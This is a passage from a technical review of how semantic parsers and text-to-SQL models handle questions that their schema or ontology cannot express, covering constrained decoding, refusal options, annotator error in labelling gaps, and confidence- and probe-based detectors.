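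A query with an invented column fails, but one with an invented search value can still run, so invented names are not always easy to notice. The query for "BOND-1" ran, as did the one for the New York Yankees in a table of Cornish teams. Where search values come from a fixed list, checking them against that list prevents wrong answers as well as failed queries.

Chethan (2026), in *Template-as-Ontology*, tested this restriction in six simulated workplaces, including a drug factory and a warehouse. He gave the model Qwen3-32B 12 tools for analysing the data and asked it one question per tool in each workplace. In the first version, the tools accepted any text as a station or supplier code. In the second, each tool's description listed the valid codes, and the platform rejected anything else. The model made up codes in 31 of 72 calls (43%) in the first version and in none in the second, where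 all 72 results were correct.

The 43% figure may be too low. Both papers' tables count 27 empty results separately from the 31 cases of made-up identifiers, but the text says that made-up identifiers caused the empty results. If they caused those 27 too, the true share is 81%.

None of the questions seems to have asked for something that didn't exist. Each published sample question has a valid expected parameter, and a question about a missing station could hardly have had a correct result. The invented symbols were wrong names for real things, so the experiment measured misnaming. Eighteen were readable versions of a code, such as "CNC-Machining" for S1, and nine were generic factory names such as "Line-1". The other four resembled real codes, such as "BOND-VOID-002" where the list had "BND-VOID-001".

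Chethan's study also compared the list with a very weak alternative. Without the list, the model had no way to know that the bonding station was called S4. The list both showed the model the valid codes and restricted its output to them, and Chethan acknowledges that his design doesn't separate the effects of its parts. Showing the model the codes without enforcing them might have worked nearly as well.

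Chethan calls the 0% rate of invented identifiers an architectural guarantee that holds for any model. He is right, but the rate would also be 0% if someone asked about a station that doesn't exist. The aircraft-parts factory has six stations, for machining, drilling, riveting, bonding, testing and final assembly. If a user asked about defects at the painting station, a model that had to pick one of the six codes might pick final assembly, and the user would get that station's defects as the painting station's.

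An outdated list of valid symbols can also create gaps. When Chethan switched the simulation from aircraft parts to drugs, the software still had the old failure codes stored and rejected three valid new ones. Other codes are valid in both factories but have different meanings. S4 means bonding in one and tablet compression in the other, so a check for valid codes would pass even if the model confused the two.

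### Queries that run but give wrong answers

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tested the value of valid names on a larger scale in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, with 500 questions about an Oracle database of orders, parts and suppliers. Their system, SAL, reads the current table and column names from the database and puts the relevant ones into the prompt. After the model (GPT-4o-mini) writes its SQL, SAL checks the column names. It repairs simple slips itself, such as ORDERDATE for O_ORDERDATE, and sends other queries back to the model with a list of valid columns. This has the same aim as constrained decoding, but the check comes after the model has written the query.

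| Outcome | No schema in the prompt | Schema written into the prompt by hand | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query failed to run | 488 | 25 | 13 |
| Query ran but gave a wrong result | 1 | 165 | 174 |
| Query gave the correct result | 11 | 310 | 313 |

SAL cut failures from 97.6% to 2.6%, but only 62.6% of the answers were correct. Of the 475 queries that no longer failed, 302 gave correct answers and 173 gave wrong ones. This is clearly a net improvement, but more than a third of the queries that ran gave wrong answers, and a user looking only at the results couldn't have told which.

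Almost all of the improvement came from showing the model the schema. The handwritten version, which had no check, produced only three fewer correct answers than SAL.

This study didn't test ontology gaps either. Each of the 500 questions had a working reference query, so the database could express them all. The researchers examined 50 of the queries that failed without a schema, and found that 41 used a table or column that didn't exist and 7 assigned a real column to the wrong table. Most of these errors are misnamings, which a model can hardly avoid if it has never seen the column names.

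The 174 wrong results had other causes. Mishra and colleagues estimate that 60 to 70% came from grouping or totalling the data wrongly, and most of the rest from joining tables incorrectly or getting a condition wrong. They had the model try again after an automatic message that its result didn't match the reference, but this corrected none of the 174. A current model would surely get more of the questions right than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but its errors would still pass any check limited to names.

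Maninger and colleagues used constrained decoding on calls to web services such as Google Calendar and Slack. They translated each service's official description into rules for the decoder and tested them on more than 20 open models, most of them now two or three years old. The rules eliminated illegal addresses and arguments entirely and, on average, more than doubled the share of correct calls. When the model had to write the whole call, about 81% of calls ran but only 28% were correct, so roughly half of all such calls ran and used only legal names but did the wrong thing. When the model had only to fill in the arguments, 57% were correct. The researchers had again made sure that every task had a solution.

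Another finding suggests why a list of names can mislead. With a service's documentation in the prompt, the models made up fewer names but added valid arguments that the task didn't need. For example, they often added an option that formats the response for human readers, which one service's documentation included for every address.

### Could a stricter constraint recognise a gap?

Constraints can cover more than names. ChopChop can enforce type rules, such as one that prevents a program from using text where it needs a number. This rule would stop the parser from answering the crime-rate question with the capital of France, but it would still allow "population" and "area", because both are numbers.

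ChopChop can also require a program to be equivalent to a reference program. In principle, a constraint this strict would expose a gap. If it captured the full meaning of a question that the inventory can't express, no query over the inventory would satisfy it, and the decoder would have no token to allow. Z would be zero, a case that Nguyen and colleagues exclude from their proof by assumption. The system could then report the gap with certainty.

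However, someone has to supply the reference. For the crime-rate question, this would be a formal statement of what "the crime rate of France" means, which is what the parser was meant to produce. In ordinary use, nobody has such a statement for a question that a user has just typed.

### Adding "none of these" to the list

A simpler change is to add a refusal to the list of permitted outputs, which makes it possible for the model to respond correctly to a gap. Without that entry, the mask that enforces a strict output format can block a refusal the model would otherwise have given, such as "the database has no crime figures".

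Masking, however, divides the probability it removes among all the permitted entries, including the new one, in proportion to what they already had. Suppose that in the crime-rate example the model gives "none of these" 0.02, taken from the 0.10 for other names. Z is now 0.22, and after the mask "population" has 0.68, "area" 0.23 and "none of these" 0.09. Most of the 0.70 that the model gave "crime_rate" has gone to "population". "None of these" ranks first only if the model gives it more than 0.15 before the mask. Whether it does depends on the prompt and on the model's training, which may include a special symbol for rejection.

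A designer could instead assign all the blocked probability to "none of these", which would then have 0.80 or more. The system would correctly decline the crime-rate question, but it would also decline the question about how many people live in France, where the model had the right concept under the wrong name.

*PhantomFill* (2026) tested models by having them fill in a form about a discussion thread that didn't contain the information they needed. Some fields accepted "insufficient evidence" as a value. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus chose such values nearly every time. All the open models failed. The best of them, Gemma 4 E4B, made something up 65% of the time when answering in free text and 92% of the time when filling in the form.

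*PhantomFill* then enforced the form with constrained decoding. Five open models made up content in 98 to 100% of cases when the form's lists had no option to indicate missing evidence, and in 100% when they had one. The models avoided this option in fields where choosing it meant admitting that the evidence was missing. They used it in other fields, so they had not overlooked it.

Open models can do better than this. The mostly open models that Sullutrone and colleagues tested usually explained the problem acceptably when the prompt invited them to. The tasks differ in several ways, so the comparison is loose, but a refusal may be easier to choose when the prompt describes it as a proper kind of response than when it is one more value in a list. *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation* (2025) reports a similar result for models that fill in the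 blanks of a prepared template. They made up substantially less when the prompt explained that "null" could stand in an empty slot, even though they had not been trained to use it.

Even a model that readily answers "none of these" has to judge when to do so. It must decide whether "born in" is close enough to "from", and whether recorded crimes divided by population would give the rate the user wants. The mask doesn't help with either decision, because it allows "none of these" in the same way as any other valid entry. A model that chooses "none of these" too readily will decline questions that the inventory can express.

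The designer must also decide where the option can appear. If it can replace only the whole query, the user doesn't learn which concept was missing. Letting it fill a single slot shows where the gap is, but the rest of the software then has to treat the query as unfinished. Many tools treat an empty field as "no restriction", so if the model correctly leaves the station blank because the factory has no painting station, they return the defects for the entire factory.

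## Why people find ontology gaps hard to recognise

To train or test a model on "none of these", researchers must identify questions for which it is the right response. Bacciu and colleagues write that recognising gaps can be hard even for experienced annotators, because nobody can keep in mind every symbol of a popular ontology such as Wikidata, which has more than 10,000 properties. The claim is plausible, but they do not measure it. They produced the labels in their study by withholding symbols, so no annotator had to find a gap by hand.

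Schema size can't be the whole explanation. Somebody could read KQA Pro's 363 relations and 846 attributes in an hour or two, and many database tables have fewer than 20 columns. All of Wikidata's property names would fit into the prompt of a current language model. Yet the models Lin and colleagues tested had the schema in their prompts and still missed many of the gaps created by withholding part of it.

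### Showing that a symbol is missing

One correct query shows that an inventory can express a question, but showing that it can't requires ruling out every symbol that might have the right meaning, whatever its name, and every combination of symbols. Wikidata's 10,000 properties form about 50 million pairs. An annotator will try only a few that seem promising and may miss the right one.

An annotator who gives up searching and writes "no such symbol" is in effect making a closed-world assumption, by treating a symbol they didn't find as one that doesn't exist. That assumption was justified for Reiter's airline because it had a complete list of flights, but the annotator has only the names that came to mind.

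### Different words for the same thing

The names people choose for things are often not the ones a system recognises. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously choose for things in five areas where computers were used. In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same word was below 20%. Their simulations showed that a system that accepts only its designer's favourite word would fail 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations.

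An ontology's designer also has to pick a name for each relation, and an annotator who tries only one word for it may do no better than the users in those simulations. Furnas and colleagues' remedy is unlimited aliasing, which means storing every word that people use for an item, and they found that it could improve the success rate several-fold. Wikidata partly does this by letting volunteers add aliases to each property, and search tools that compare meanings instead of spellings help further. But an alias can only lead to a symbol that exists. If a search for "crime rate" finds nothing, either the ontology has no such relation or nobody has added that alias to it.

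Many searches fail for reasons that don't show a concept is missing. *Analysis of medical student content searches that resulted in unidentified UMLS concepts* (Rosenbaum, Denny and Spickard) examined searches of a medical school's curriculum that matched nothing in the UMLS, a large American collection of medical vocabularies. The most common causes were misspellings (38.5%) and unrecognised abbreviations (11.6%).

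### How much a failed search proves

Suppose that 10% of questions have an ontology gap and that, when a symbol exists, an annotator's search finds it 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, 100 have gaps, and the search fails for all of them. It also fails for 180 of the other 900. An annotator who labelled all 280 questions as gaps would be wrong about 180 of them, or 64%.

If g is the share of questions with a gap and s is the chance of finding a symbol that exists, then

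P(gap | search fails) = g / (g + (1 − g)(1 − s)).

Raising s from 80% to 95% cuts the misses from 180 to 45, so 69% of failed searches are then due to a gap. The table gives the result for other values.

| Share of questions with a gap | s = 20% | s = 80% | s = 95% | s = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 9% | 29% | 67% |
| 10% | 12% | 36% | 69% | 92% |
| 33% | 38% | 71% | 91% | 98% |

The 20% column roughly matches the success rate of one guess at a name under the conditions Furnas and colleagues describe. The bottom row has about the same share of unanswerable questions as GrailQAbility, and in that row even a mediocre search looks fairly trustworthy. Gaps are probably rarer in real users' questions. In the commercial product that Wang, Gao and colleagues studied, missing columns accounted for about 6% of the questions that failed, and presumably for a smaller share of all questions.

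A second annotator helps only partly, because a relation with an odd name is hard for everybody to find. If the second annotator also finds 80% of existing symbols, independently of the first, only 36 of the 180 misses remain and the figure rises from 36% to 74%. If the second finds only half of what the first missed, 90 misses remain and the figure is 53%. Measuring how often the two agree won't expose the problem, because annotators who both overlook a relation agree that it doesn't exist.

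### "No match" on a second look

Medical terminology provides the best data on this, because hospitals and regulators often have to match terms from one list to another. *MedDRA* is a list of standard terms for reporting the side effects of drugs, and SNOMED CT is a much larger terminology for patient records. *Determining correspondences between high-frequency MedDRA concepts and SNOMED* examines 786 MedDRA terms that needed matching by hand. For 240 of them, SNOMED CT had the concept under a name that the earlier matching had missed. Another 493 could be expressed by combining two or three SNOMED CT concepts. Only the remaining 53 could not be expressed, so labelling all 786 as gaps would have been wrong for 93% of them.

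In an earlier collection of hospital notes, annotators had marked about 30% of the mentions of disorders as having no matching SNOMED CT concept. In *CUILESS2016*, Osborne, Neu and colleagues (2018) rechecked 5,397 of these mentions and found concepts for all but eight. Three of the eight weren't disorders and two were too ambiguous to interpret. The other three were "echogenic kidney", "tortous aorta" and "making grammatical errors".

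The original annotators' rules required a single concept and excluded the category "findings", which its creators had found too much of a catch-all to use consistently. The new annotators could use all of SNOMED CT and combine as many concepts as they liked, so most of the old labels were correct for the smaller inventory but wrong for the larger one. This is a good reason to state exactly what the inventory contains before asking anyone to label gaps.

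The new rules may also have been too loose. Annotators could list several concepts without specifying how they relate, and one annotator expressed "surgical defect" as "operative surgery" plus "cicatrix", a scar. A query for patients with both would return people who had an operation and an unrelated scar. If a query must always return the right answer, some of the 5,389 mentions that received concepts probably still have a gap.

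Two annotators independently labelled 1,929 of the mentions and chose exactly the same concepts for 52.4%. For the word "redness", one picked "Erythema", the medical term for red skin, and the other picked "Redness". With partial credit for related concepts, agreement rose to 78.2%. Osborne and colleagues also cite a test in which three professional coding companies agreed on the main SNOMED CT concept only 33% of the time. Experts therefore often disagree about which symbol fits, but testing the claim about experienced annotators would require measuring how often experts agree that no symbol fits, which these figures don't cover.

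### How close a match has to be

The arithmetic above assumed that an annotator never accepts a wrong symbol. In practice, a search usually finds a similar symbol, and the annotator has to decide whether it is close enough to use.

Schuler, Sedlmayr and Henke (2026), in *Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making*, looked in SNOMED CT for 189 concepts that influence doctors' decisions, such as a patient's preferences or a doctor's workload. Two reviewers searched independently and made the same choice for 130 of them (68.8%). For 116 of those, they also agreed on how close the match was. After they settled their differences by discussion, 108 concepts had a counterpart with the same meaning, 46 had only a partial match and 35 had none.

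The share of gaps is therefore 19% if partial matches count as matches and 43% if they don't. One partial match paired "interests" with "Interested". A system that used that match would answer a question about a patient's interests by reporting whether the patient is interested.

The difference was far larger in a test from the 1990s. In *Evaluating the coverage of controlled health data terminologies*, Humphreys, McCray and Cheh (1997) had 63 participants search more than 30 medical vocabularies for 41,127 terms they needed. After experts reviewed the results, 58% of the terms had an exact match, 41% had a related concept and 1% had nothing. An annotator who accepted related concepts would report a gap rate of 1%, while one who required exact matches would report 42%.

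For 28% of the terms, the vocabularies had only a more general concept. Of these terms, 86% shared words with the general concept but added detail, as "severe headache on the left side" does to "headache". The shared words make the general concept easy to accept as a match, but a query for "headache" would return every patient with a headache of any kind.

### Reference queries with the wrong column

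Annotators of text-to-SQL benchmarks have also made this kind of mistake. One question in *BIRD* asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The annotators added a note that "Grades 1 through 12 means K-12" and used the column for K-12 enrolment, which includes kindergarten. If the database has no figure for grades 1 to 12 alone, the question has an ontology gap and its official answer is a substitution.

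Jin and Zhu (2026) found this example while auditing two benchmarks for *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 flagged suspicious examples, and human experts judged each one and looked for similar errors elsewhere. They found mistakes in 263 of 498 *BIRD* examples (52.8%) and in 76 of 121 examples from Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%), a harder successor to Spider.

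The most common problem was a poor understanding of the schema or the data. This broad category includes mistakes in combining tables, but some cases plainly involve the wrong symbol. For six questions about who had posted something on a website, the reference queries looked up who had edited the post, although another table recorded its owner. In a database of Californian schools, the annotators had marked the column that distinguished schools from districts as not useful.

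Errors of this broad kind affected 31% of the *BIRD* examples and 36% of the *Spider 2.0-Snow* ones. The difference is small, even though *Spider 2.0-Snow*'s databases average 812 columns and *BIRD*'s are much smaller. Not knowing what the columns mean seems to matter more than how many there are, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

The audit also shows how much a careful search can miss. *BIRD* had used two annotators who worked separately, followed by an expert review. Another team's SQL experts later found 161 faulty examples in the same set, and Jin and Zhu then found 102 more. These counts don't measure how well people label gaps, because every question in these benchmarks has a reference query. But if specialists overlook existing columns and accept ones that don't quite fit, they may also be wrong when they judge that no suitable column exists.

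### Errors that experts didn't look for

Ontology gaps are harder for users to recognise than for annotators, because users see an answer and usually don't search the inventory. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied what experts notice in answers about scientific papers. The task involved no ontology, but some of the errors closely resembled invention and substitution.

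Ten scientists and engineers each chose three of their own papers and asked 12 questions about them. The system that answered used Mixtral, a fairly small open model from 2023. In a two-hour session, the experts first commented freely on the answers, then went through an inventory of 34 questions based on error types that the researchers had collected beforehand.

The system often fabricated citation details, such as authors, journals and page numbers. One of the ten experts noted this in the first part, by chance, when they saw a mistake in their own name. With the inventory, eight noted it according to the paper's table, although its text names only five. By contrast, all ten noted misreadings of a paper's content unprompted.

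The experts knew their subject, so they could easily spot false statements about it. A fabricated reference, like an invented relation, looks the same as a real one, and readers can only tell that it is wrong by looking it up.

The errors most like substitution were answers to a different question, which readers can't catch by looking something up. One expert asked how diffractive optics are made and received a mostly accurate account of their properties and uses. The expert said, "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked." Only one expert noted such an answer in the first part of the session, and two did with the inventory. Another expert worried that readers who didn't know a paper well would never notice that an answer had left out an important section.

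These numbers count experts, not errors, so they aren't detection rates. Every expert used the inventory second, and no comparison group reread the answers without it, so part of the improvement may have come from a second look. Still, a jump from one to eight is hard to explain by rereading alone, and it suggests that people miss some errors mainly because they don't think to check for them. The experts found 34 questions tiring, but an annotator of ontology gaps could use a much shorter inventory, perhaps just "Which symbol stands for each concept in the question?" This would prompt the annotator to search for a gap, but the search could still fail for the reasons above.

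### What deleting symbols leaves out

Researchers who remove symbols themselves, as in GrailQAbility and the work of Bacciu and colleagues, can produce thousands of labelled questions without asking anyone to search for a symbol and prove that it is missing.

A concept may still be expressible after its symbol is deleted, because another valid query may survive, as Sawhney and colleagues found. For example, Bacciu and colleagues withheld "mother" but not its inverse, "child". If "child" is still available, a query can find everyone who has a given person as a child, which normally leaves two candidates. They also withheld "sex or gender", which would identify the mother, but a query language that can exclude results could still remove the father and return the mother. They withheld both "replaces" and "replaced by", so neither can be used to express the other.

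Withheld symbols may also differ from the ones that real users miss. Bacciu and colleagues gave priority to rarely used symbols so that they could withhold many different ones and still have enough training data. Their list therefore includes "reason for deprecation", "sourcing circumstances" and "retrieved", which record how volunteers maintain Wikidata's statements and which few people would ever ask about. The questions' wording is also unrealistic. KQA Pro's questions began as templates, so a question about a withheld relation often contains the relation's name or something close to it. An annotator could look up that name, whereas a real user might use a word that no designer thought of.

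Real gaps also cluster by subject. In the study by Schuler and colleagues, SNOMED CT covered 70 of the 75 concepts about patients but only 7 of the 14 about institutions, such as a hospital's resources or culture. They attribute this to SNOMED CT's main use in patient records. Tests that delete scattered symbols leave most related symbols in place, so a parser nearly always has something similar to substitute. When a whole subject is missing, the parser has fewer similar symbols to substitute, and the question may be unfamiliar enough for it to detect the gap. Deletion tests could therefore make some real gaps seem harder to detect than they are, although the tests' convenient wording has the opposite effect.

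Anyone willing to search can find natural gaps. All 35 concepts that Schuler and colleagues couldn't find in SNOMED CT had at least a rough counterpart in another vocabulary, and 14 had one with the same meaning. But their method would overcount gaps for question answering, because they deliberately didn't try combinations of SNOMED CT concepts. Humphreys and colleagues addressed this problem by having the editors of two of the vocabularies search for missed matches and valid combinations for a random sample of the terms without an exact match. If an ontology's editors could express 30 out of 100 sampled "gaps", about 30% of the remaining gap labels would probably be wrong too, plus any errors the editors had missed.

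## Detecting a gap from the model's own signals

When a parser has to write a query for a question that its symbols cannot express, it may behave differently than it does on questions they can. For example, it may spread its probability over several names, or its internal activations may follow an unusual pattern. A program that detected these signs could withhold the query without searching the inventory of symbols.

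Bacciu and colleagues tested this idea on ontology gaps. Using their Hallucination Simulation Framework, they withheld symbols from a parser's training and then asked it questions that need those symbols. They trained a second, much smaller network to select which of the parser's queries to deliver.

### Withholding symbols from KQA Pro

Bacciu and colleagues withheld 110 of KQA Pro's symbols and divided them into three separate groups: 58 for training the detector, 10 for tuning it and 42 for the final test. The detector might train on questions about "employer" and "place of marriage" and then be tested on questions about "military rank" and "prize money", so it can't succeed by memorizing which relations are missing.

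The parser was BART-base, a language model from 2019, trained on 59,120 questions that needed none of the withheld symbols. The detector's ordinary questions were all new to the parser, so the detector couldn't score well just by telling questions the parser had seen in training from new ones. The final test had 19,679 ordinary questions and 1,467 gap questions.

The paper states that the withheld symbols were rare, with at most two occurrences each, but this can't be right as worded. At that rate, 110 symbols can appear in at most 220 questions, but the paper counts 5,906 gap questions, about 54 per symbol. Perhaps the researchers counted something other than questions. The main result doesn't depend on this discrepancy, because the three groups still don't overlap. But the 1,467 test questions cover only 42 symbols, so they are much less varied than one would expect from their number.

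The parser's queries ran for 46.3% of the gap questions in the test, compared with 92.6% of the ordinary ones. When it had no symbol for "killed by", for instance, it wrote a valid query about a place of birth instead. A failed query therefore already hints at a gap. By these figures, about 35% of the queries that failed came from gap questions, compared with under 4% of those that ran. The detector's scores cover only the queries that ran, about 18,200 from ordinary questions and 680 from gap questions.

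### Four signals

The confidence score is the probability that the parser gave its own query, adjusted for length:

CS = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token and n is the number of tokens. Without the root, long queries would always look doubtful. Twenty tokens at 0.98 each multiply to 0.67 and forty to 0.45, but the root gives 0.98 for both. Unfortunately, it also dilutes doubt about a single name. If a parser gives nineteen tokens 0.99 each and the relation only 0.30, the score is still 0.93. A gap often affects just one slot in a query, so this is a real weakness, and Bacciu and colleagues list the probabilities of individual tokens among the things they did not test.

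A second signal comes from dropout, which switches off a random part of a network. Engineers normally use it only in training, to stop the network from relying too much on a few neurons. Bacciu and colleagues left it on after training, ran each question 30 times and measured the variance of the confidence score. A large variance suggests that the query depends on which neurons happened to be active.

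The third signal is the activations of the encoder, the part of the parser that processes the question. Activations are the numbers the encoder computes in each layer. The researchers pooled them over the words of the question and took the variance, so the detector has no information about which word produced an unusual value.

The fourth approach needs no separate detector. Bacciu and colleagues added a rejection symbol to the parser's vocabulary and trained the parser to output it for the gap questions in the training set. In the test, the parser correctly rejected none of the gap questions. They explain that it had memorised the training examples instead of learning to recognise gaps.

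Despite this failure, a parser can learn to refuse. On GrailQAbility, RnG-KBQA learned to recognise most of the gaps with wholly unfamiliar symbols, even without a threshold. It receives candidate queries from the knowledge base along with the question, so it can detect when none of them fits. BART received only the question, and nothing in a question about military rank shows that the ontology lacks the relation.

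For the other three signals, the detector is a small network that takes one or more of them as input and returns "accept" or "reject". It needs about 184,000 arithmetic operations per question, compared with 2.49 billion for the parser, although the dropout signal also requires the 30 extra runs.

### A detector that detects nothing scores 0.49

Bacciu and colleagues measure detection with macro F1. For the accepted queries, precision P is the share that are correct, and recall R is the share of all correct queries that the detector accepts. These combine into

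F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The same calculation for the rejected queries gives a second F1. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

A detector that accepts every query would have an average F1 of 0.49. About 11% of the 18,200 ordinary queries that ran were wrong for other reasons. Excluding them leaves about 16,200 correct queries and the 680 gap queries, so precision for accepted queries is 16,200 / 16,880 = 0.96. Recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.98. F1 for rejected queries is 0 because the detector never rejects anything.

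The table gives macro F1 for three tests, each mixing correct queries with one kind of wrong query. The first row is calculated from the paper's counts and precision figures.

| Method | Ontology gaps | Ordinary parser errors | Out-of-domain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.490 | 0.471 | 0.466 |
| Reject symbol | 0.490 | 0.471 | 0.466 |
| Confidence, fixed threshold | 0.480 | 0.653 | 0.456 |
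| Dropout, fixed threshold | 0.452 | 0.439 | 0.428 |
| Activations, trained detector | 0.498 | 0.474 | 0.466 |
| Dropout, trained detector | 0.490 | 0.471 | 0.541 |
| Confidence, trained detector | 0.648 | 0.591 | 0.552 |
| Confidence and dropout, trained detector | 0.654 | 0.617 | 0.537 |
| Activations and confidence, trained detector | 0.701 | 0.643 | 0.703 |
| All three signals, trained detector | 0.659 | 0.660 | 0.618 |

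The paper reports an improvement of about 21% on ontology gaps, which is the 21-point difference between its score of 0.701 and the 0.490 of a method that detects nothing. The trained detector reached 0.648 with confidence as its only input, and adding activations raised this by about 5 points. The scores are averages over ten training runs, with standard deviations of 0.030 and 0.040, so the 5-point gain is probably not just chance variation in training. Whether it would hold for a different choice of withheld symbols is unknown.

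Activations alone were practically useless for detecting gaps, scoring 0.498, but they helped when combined with confidence. Perhaps the same level of confidence means different things for different kinds of question, and the activations indicate the kind. Adding dropout as a third signal made gap detection worse.

Based on the precision and recall the paper reports, the best detector caught roughly 315 of the 680 gap queries and rejected roughly 500 of the 16,200 correct ones. More than half of the wrong answers caused by gaps would still have reached the user. With confidence alone, the detector caught roughly 240 gap queries and rejected about 400 correct ones, but this estimate is less reliable because those runs varied more.

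In the same reconstruction, the fixed confidence threshold rejected nearly 600 correct queries and the fixed dropout threshold some 2,300, but both rejected practically no gap queries. Rejecting queries at random would have caught more gaps. The trained detector found about a third of the gaps from the confidence score alone, so the thresholds were probably set or applied badly, and their results are weak evidence about the signals themselves.

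Users would see a modest benefit. The share of delivered queries with a correct answer rose from 93% to 97%. But the fixed confidence threshold reached 96% while missing the gaps, so most of the improvement seems to come from catching ordinary errors.

The best score also doesn't show that the detector recognises gaps in particular. The gap test contains only correct queries and gap queries, so any method that detects queries that are probably wrong will do well on it. The detector only accepts or rejects a query, and Bacciu and colleagues did not test one that separates gaps from other errors. A system that used it could decline to answer but couldn't explain that a concept was missing. It might also reject questions about a relation that somebody had just added to the ontology, because that relation would be absent from the parser's training, as the withheld symbols were.

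Close substitutions were among the hardest errors to detect. When the parser's query contained only one or two wrong symbols, the best detector still missed at least 30% of the errors, and the fixed threshold missed at least half. Out-of-domain requests, such as "Turn on the lights!", are less dangerous. The paper's precision figures imply that only about 7% of the 35,420 such requests produced a query that ran, compared with 46% of the gap questions.

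### Confidence on an unfamiliar database

Larger parsers can be as confident in a wrong name as in the correct one. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) found that a fine-tuned model's probabilities clustered near 1 for both correct and incorrect table and column names. Instead of relying on these probabilities, the paper uses signals inside the model to predict where the generated name departs from the correct one.

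Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, compute the entropy of the model's choice at each token and score the query by the highest value, which avoids the dilution caused by averaging. They reason that a query is only as reliable as its least certain token. In the earlier example, the relation with a probability of 0.30 would probably determine the whole query's score. For their GPT-4 parser, they had to average over tokens because they couldn't access the probabilities of the tokens GPT-4 didn't choose.

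They tested the detector on questions about hospital records, some of which the database couldn't answer, and on questions over databases the parser had never seen. For the larger of their two T5 parsers, one version of the detector caught 92% of the errors on the hospital questions, and 8.6% of the queries it rejected were correct. On the new databases, it caught 82% of the errors, but 44% of the queries it rejected were correct.

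Somov and Tutubalina also found that low confidence was better at revealing unanswerable questions than badly written queries. This is encouraging for detecting gaps, but it holds for a database the parser knows. On a new database, every column name is unfamiliar, so confidence falls for valid names too. Similarly, after the parsers tested on GrailQAbility learned to decline questions, their accuracy on answerable ones fell most where a valid symbol was new to them.

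### Scoring whole candidate queries

A parser can also construct complete queries first and then judge how well each one fits the question. Faldu, Bhattacharya and Mausam (2024), in *RetinaQA*, built a parser of this kind. For the question about which book Quentin Blake illustrated, it would work roughly as follows:

1. It links "Quentin Blake" to his entry in the knowledge base.
2. It follows the stored facts around that entry for up to two steps, turns each path into a query and keeps the ten that best match the question.
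3. Separately, it writes a sketch of the query with blanks for the names, such as "books with [relation] to [person]".
4. It retrieves the ten relations and ten types that seem most relevant and fills the blanks with every valid combination.
5. A T5 model gives each complete query a score for how well it fits the question.
6. If the best score is below a threshold, the parser declines. Otherwise it runs the best query.

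If the "illustrator" relation is missing, the candidates might use "writer", "designer" and "author of foreword". One of them must rank first, but its score may still be low. If only the fact about Blake's illustrations is missing, step 2 finds no path to the right query, but steps 3 and 4 can still build it because they use the list of relations, not the facts.

In the older parsers that turned scores into probabilities over a closed list, only the differences between scores mattered. The threshold addresses this weakness, but it works only if scores are comparable across questions. RetinaQA's training doesn't guarantee that they are, because it rewards the model for ranking the right query above the others for the same question. The remaining errors reflect this problem. On questions with missing data, 45% of the errors involved the threshold and only 5% the ranking.

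Faldu and colleagues compared RetinaQA with three earlier parsers on GrailQAbility. All four were trained on both answerable and unanswerable questions, and declined to answer when their confidence fell below a threshold. The figures are the percentages of questions for which each parser produced exactly the right output.

| Parser | Answerable | All unanswerable | Missing type | Missing relation | Missing fact |
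|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RnG-KBQA | 68.1 | 67.2 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 32.5 |
| TIARA | 67.0 | 66.7 | 83.8 | 72.4 | 52.9 |
| Pangu | 71.6 | 55.0 | 90.7 | 78.4 | 1.0 |
| RetinaQA | 75.2 | 82.1 | 90.2 | 81.9 | 76.1 |

The figures for TIARA differ from those Patidar and colleagues reported, probably because Faldu and colleagues reran TIARA with the same entity linker as the other parsers.

RetinaQA scored 82.1% on unanswerable questions, by far the best overall result, but most of its lead comes from questions with missing facts, where the right output is an ordinary query. On missing relations, the clearest ontology gaps in the set, RnG-KBQA was 3.6 points ahead. RetinaQA still looks like the better choice because it handled answerable questions much better and confused missing facts with missing relations far less often.

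Removing the threshold cut RetinaQA's score on unanswerable questions from 82.1% to 40.1% and raised its score on answerable ones only from 75.2% to 77.0%.

The evidence favors scoring candidates over generating queries more strongly when the parsers train only on answerable questions, as most real parsers do. In that setting, RetinaQA reached 62.1% on missing relations and Pangu, which also scores candidates, reached 79.6%. The two parsers that generate the final query reached 46.6% and 28.1%. Like the detector of Bacciu and colleagues, RetinaQA doesn't report which concept was missing, a task Faldu and colleagues leave to future work.

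### Reading a model before it writes any SQL

After a large language model reads a question and a schema, its internal numbers, called hidden states, may already indicate whether the two match. In *LatentRefusal*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a detector, called a probe, that reads these hidden states before the model writes any SQL.

The model reads the schema and the question. A probe then takes the hidden states from one layer near the middle and estimates the probability that the question is answerable. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system refuses. The model doesn't change during training, and the probe adds about 2 milliseconds.

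Most of the prompt is schema, and the evidence of a gap may be one word in the question that matches no column. Ren and colleagues therefore gave the probe a gate that learns to give less weight to irrelevant parts of the input. On TriageSQL, one of their test sets, the full probe scored an F1 of 87.1%, compared with 70.4% for a simple linear probe.

The average F1 over four test sets was 88.5% with Llama 3.1 8B and 88.8% with Qwen3 8B. This is F1 for one class, not the macro average, so a probe that always gives the same verdict would get a different score. The TriageSQL results imply that about half of the questions were answerable, so such a probe could have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 67%. The linear probe scored barely above that, as did some of the methods that Ren and colleagues used for comparison.

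On TriageSQL, the probe at the best layer had a reported precision of 77.2% and a recall of 99.8%. With balanced classes, this means that it got nearly all of one class right and about 30% of the other wrong. It either refused about 30% of the answerable questions or let through about 30% of the unanswerable ones, depending on which class was counted as positive.

### How much of the test concerns missing symbols

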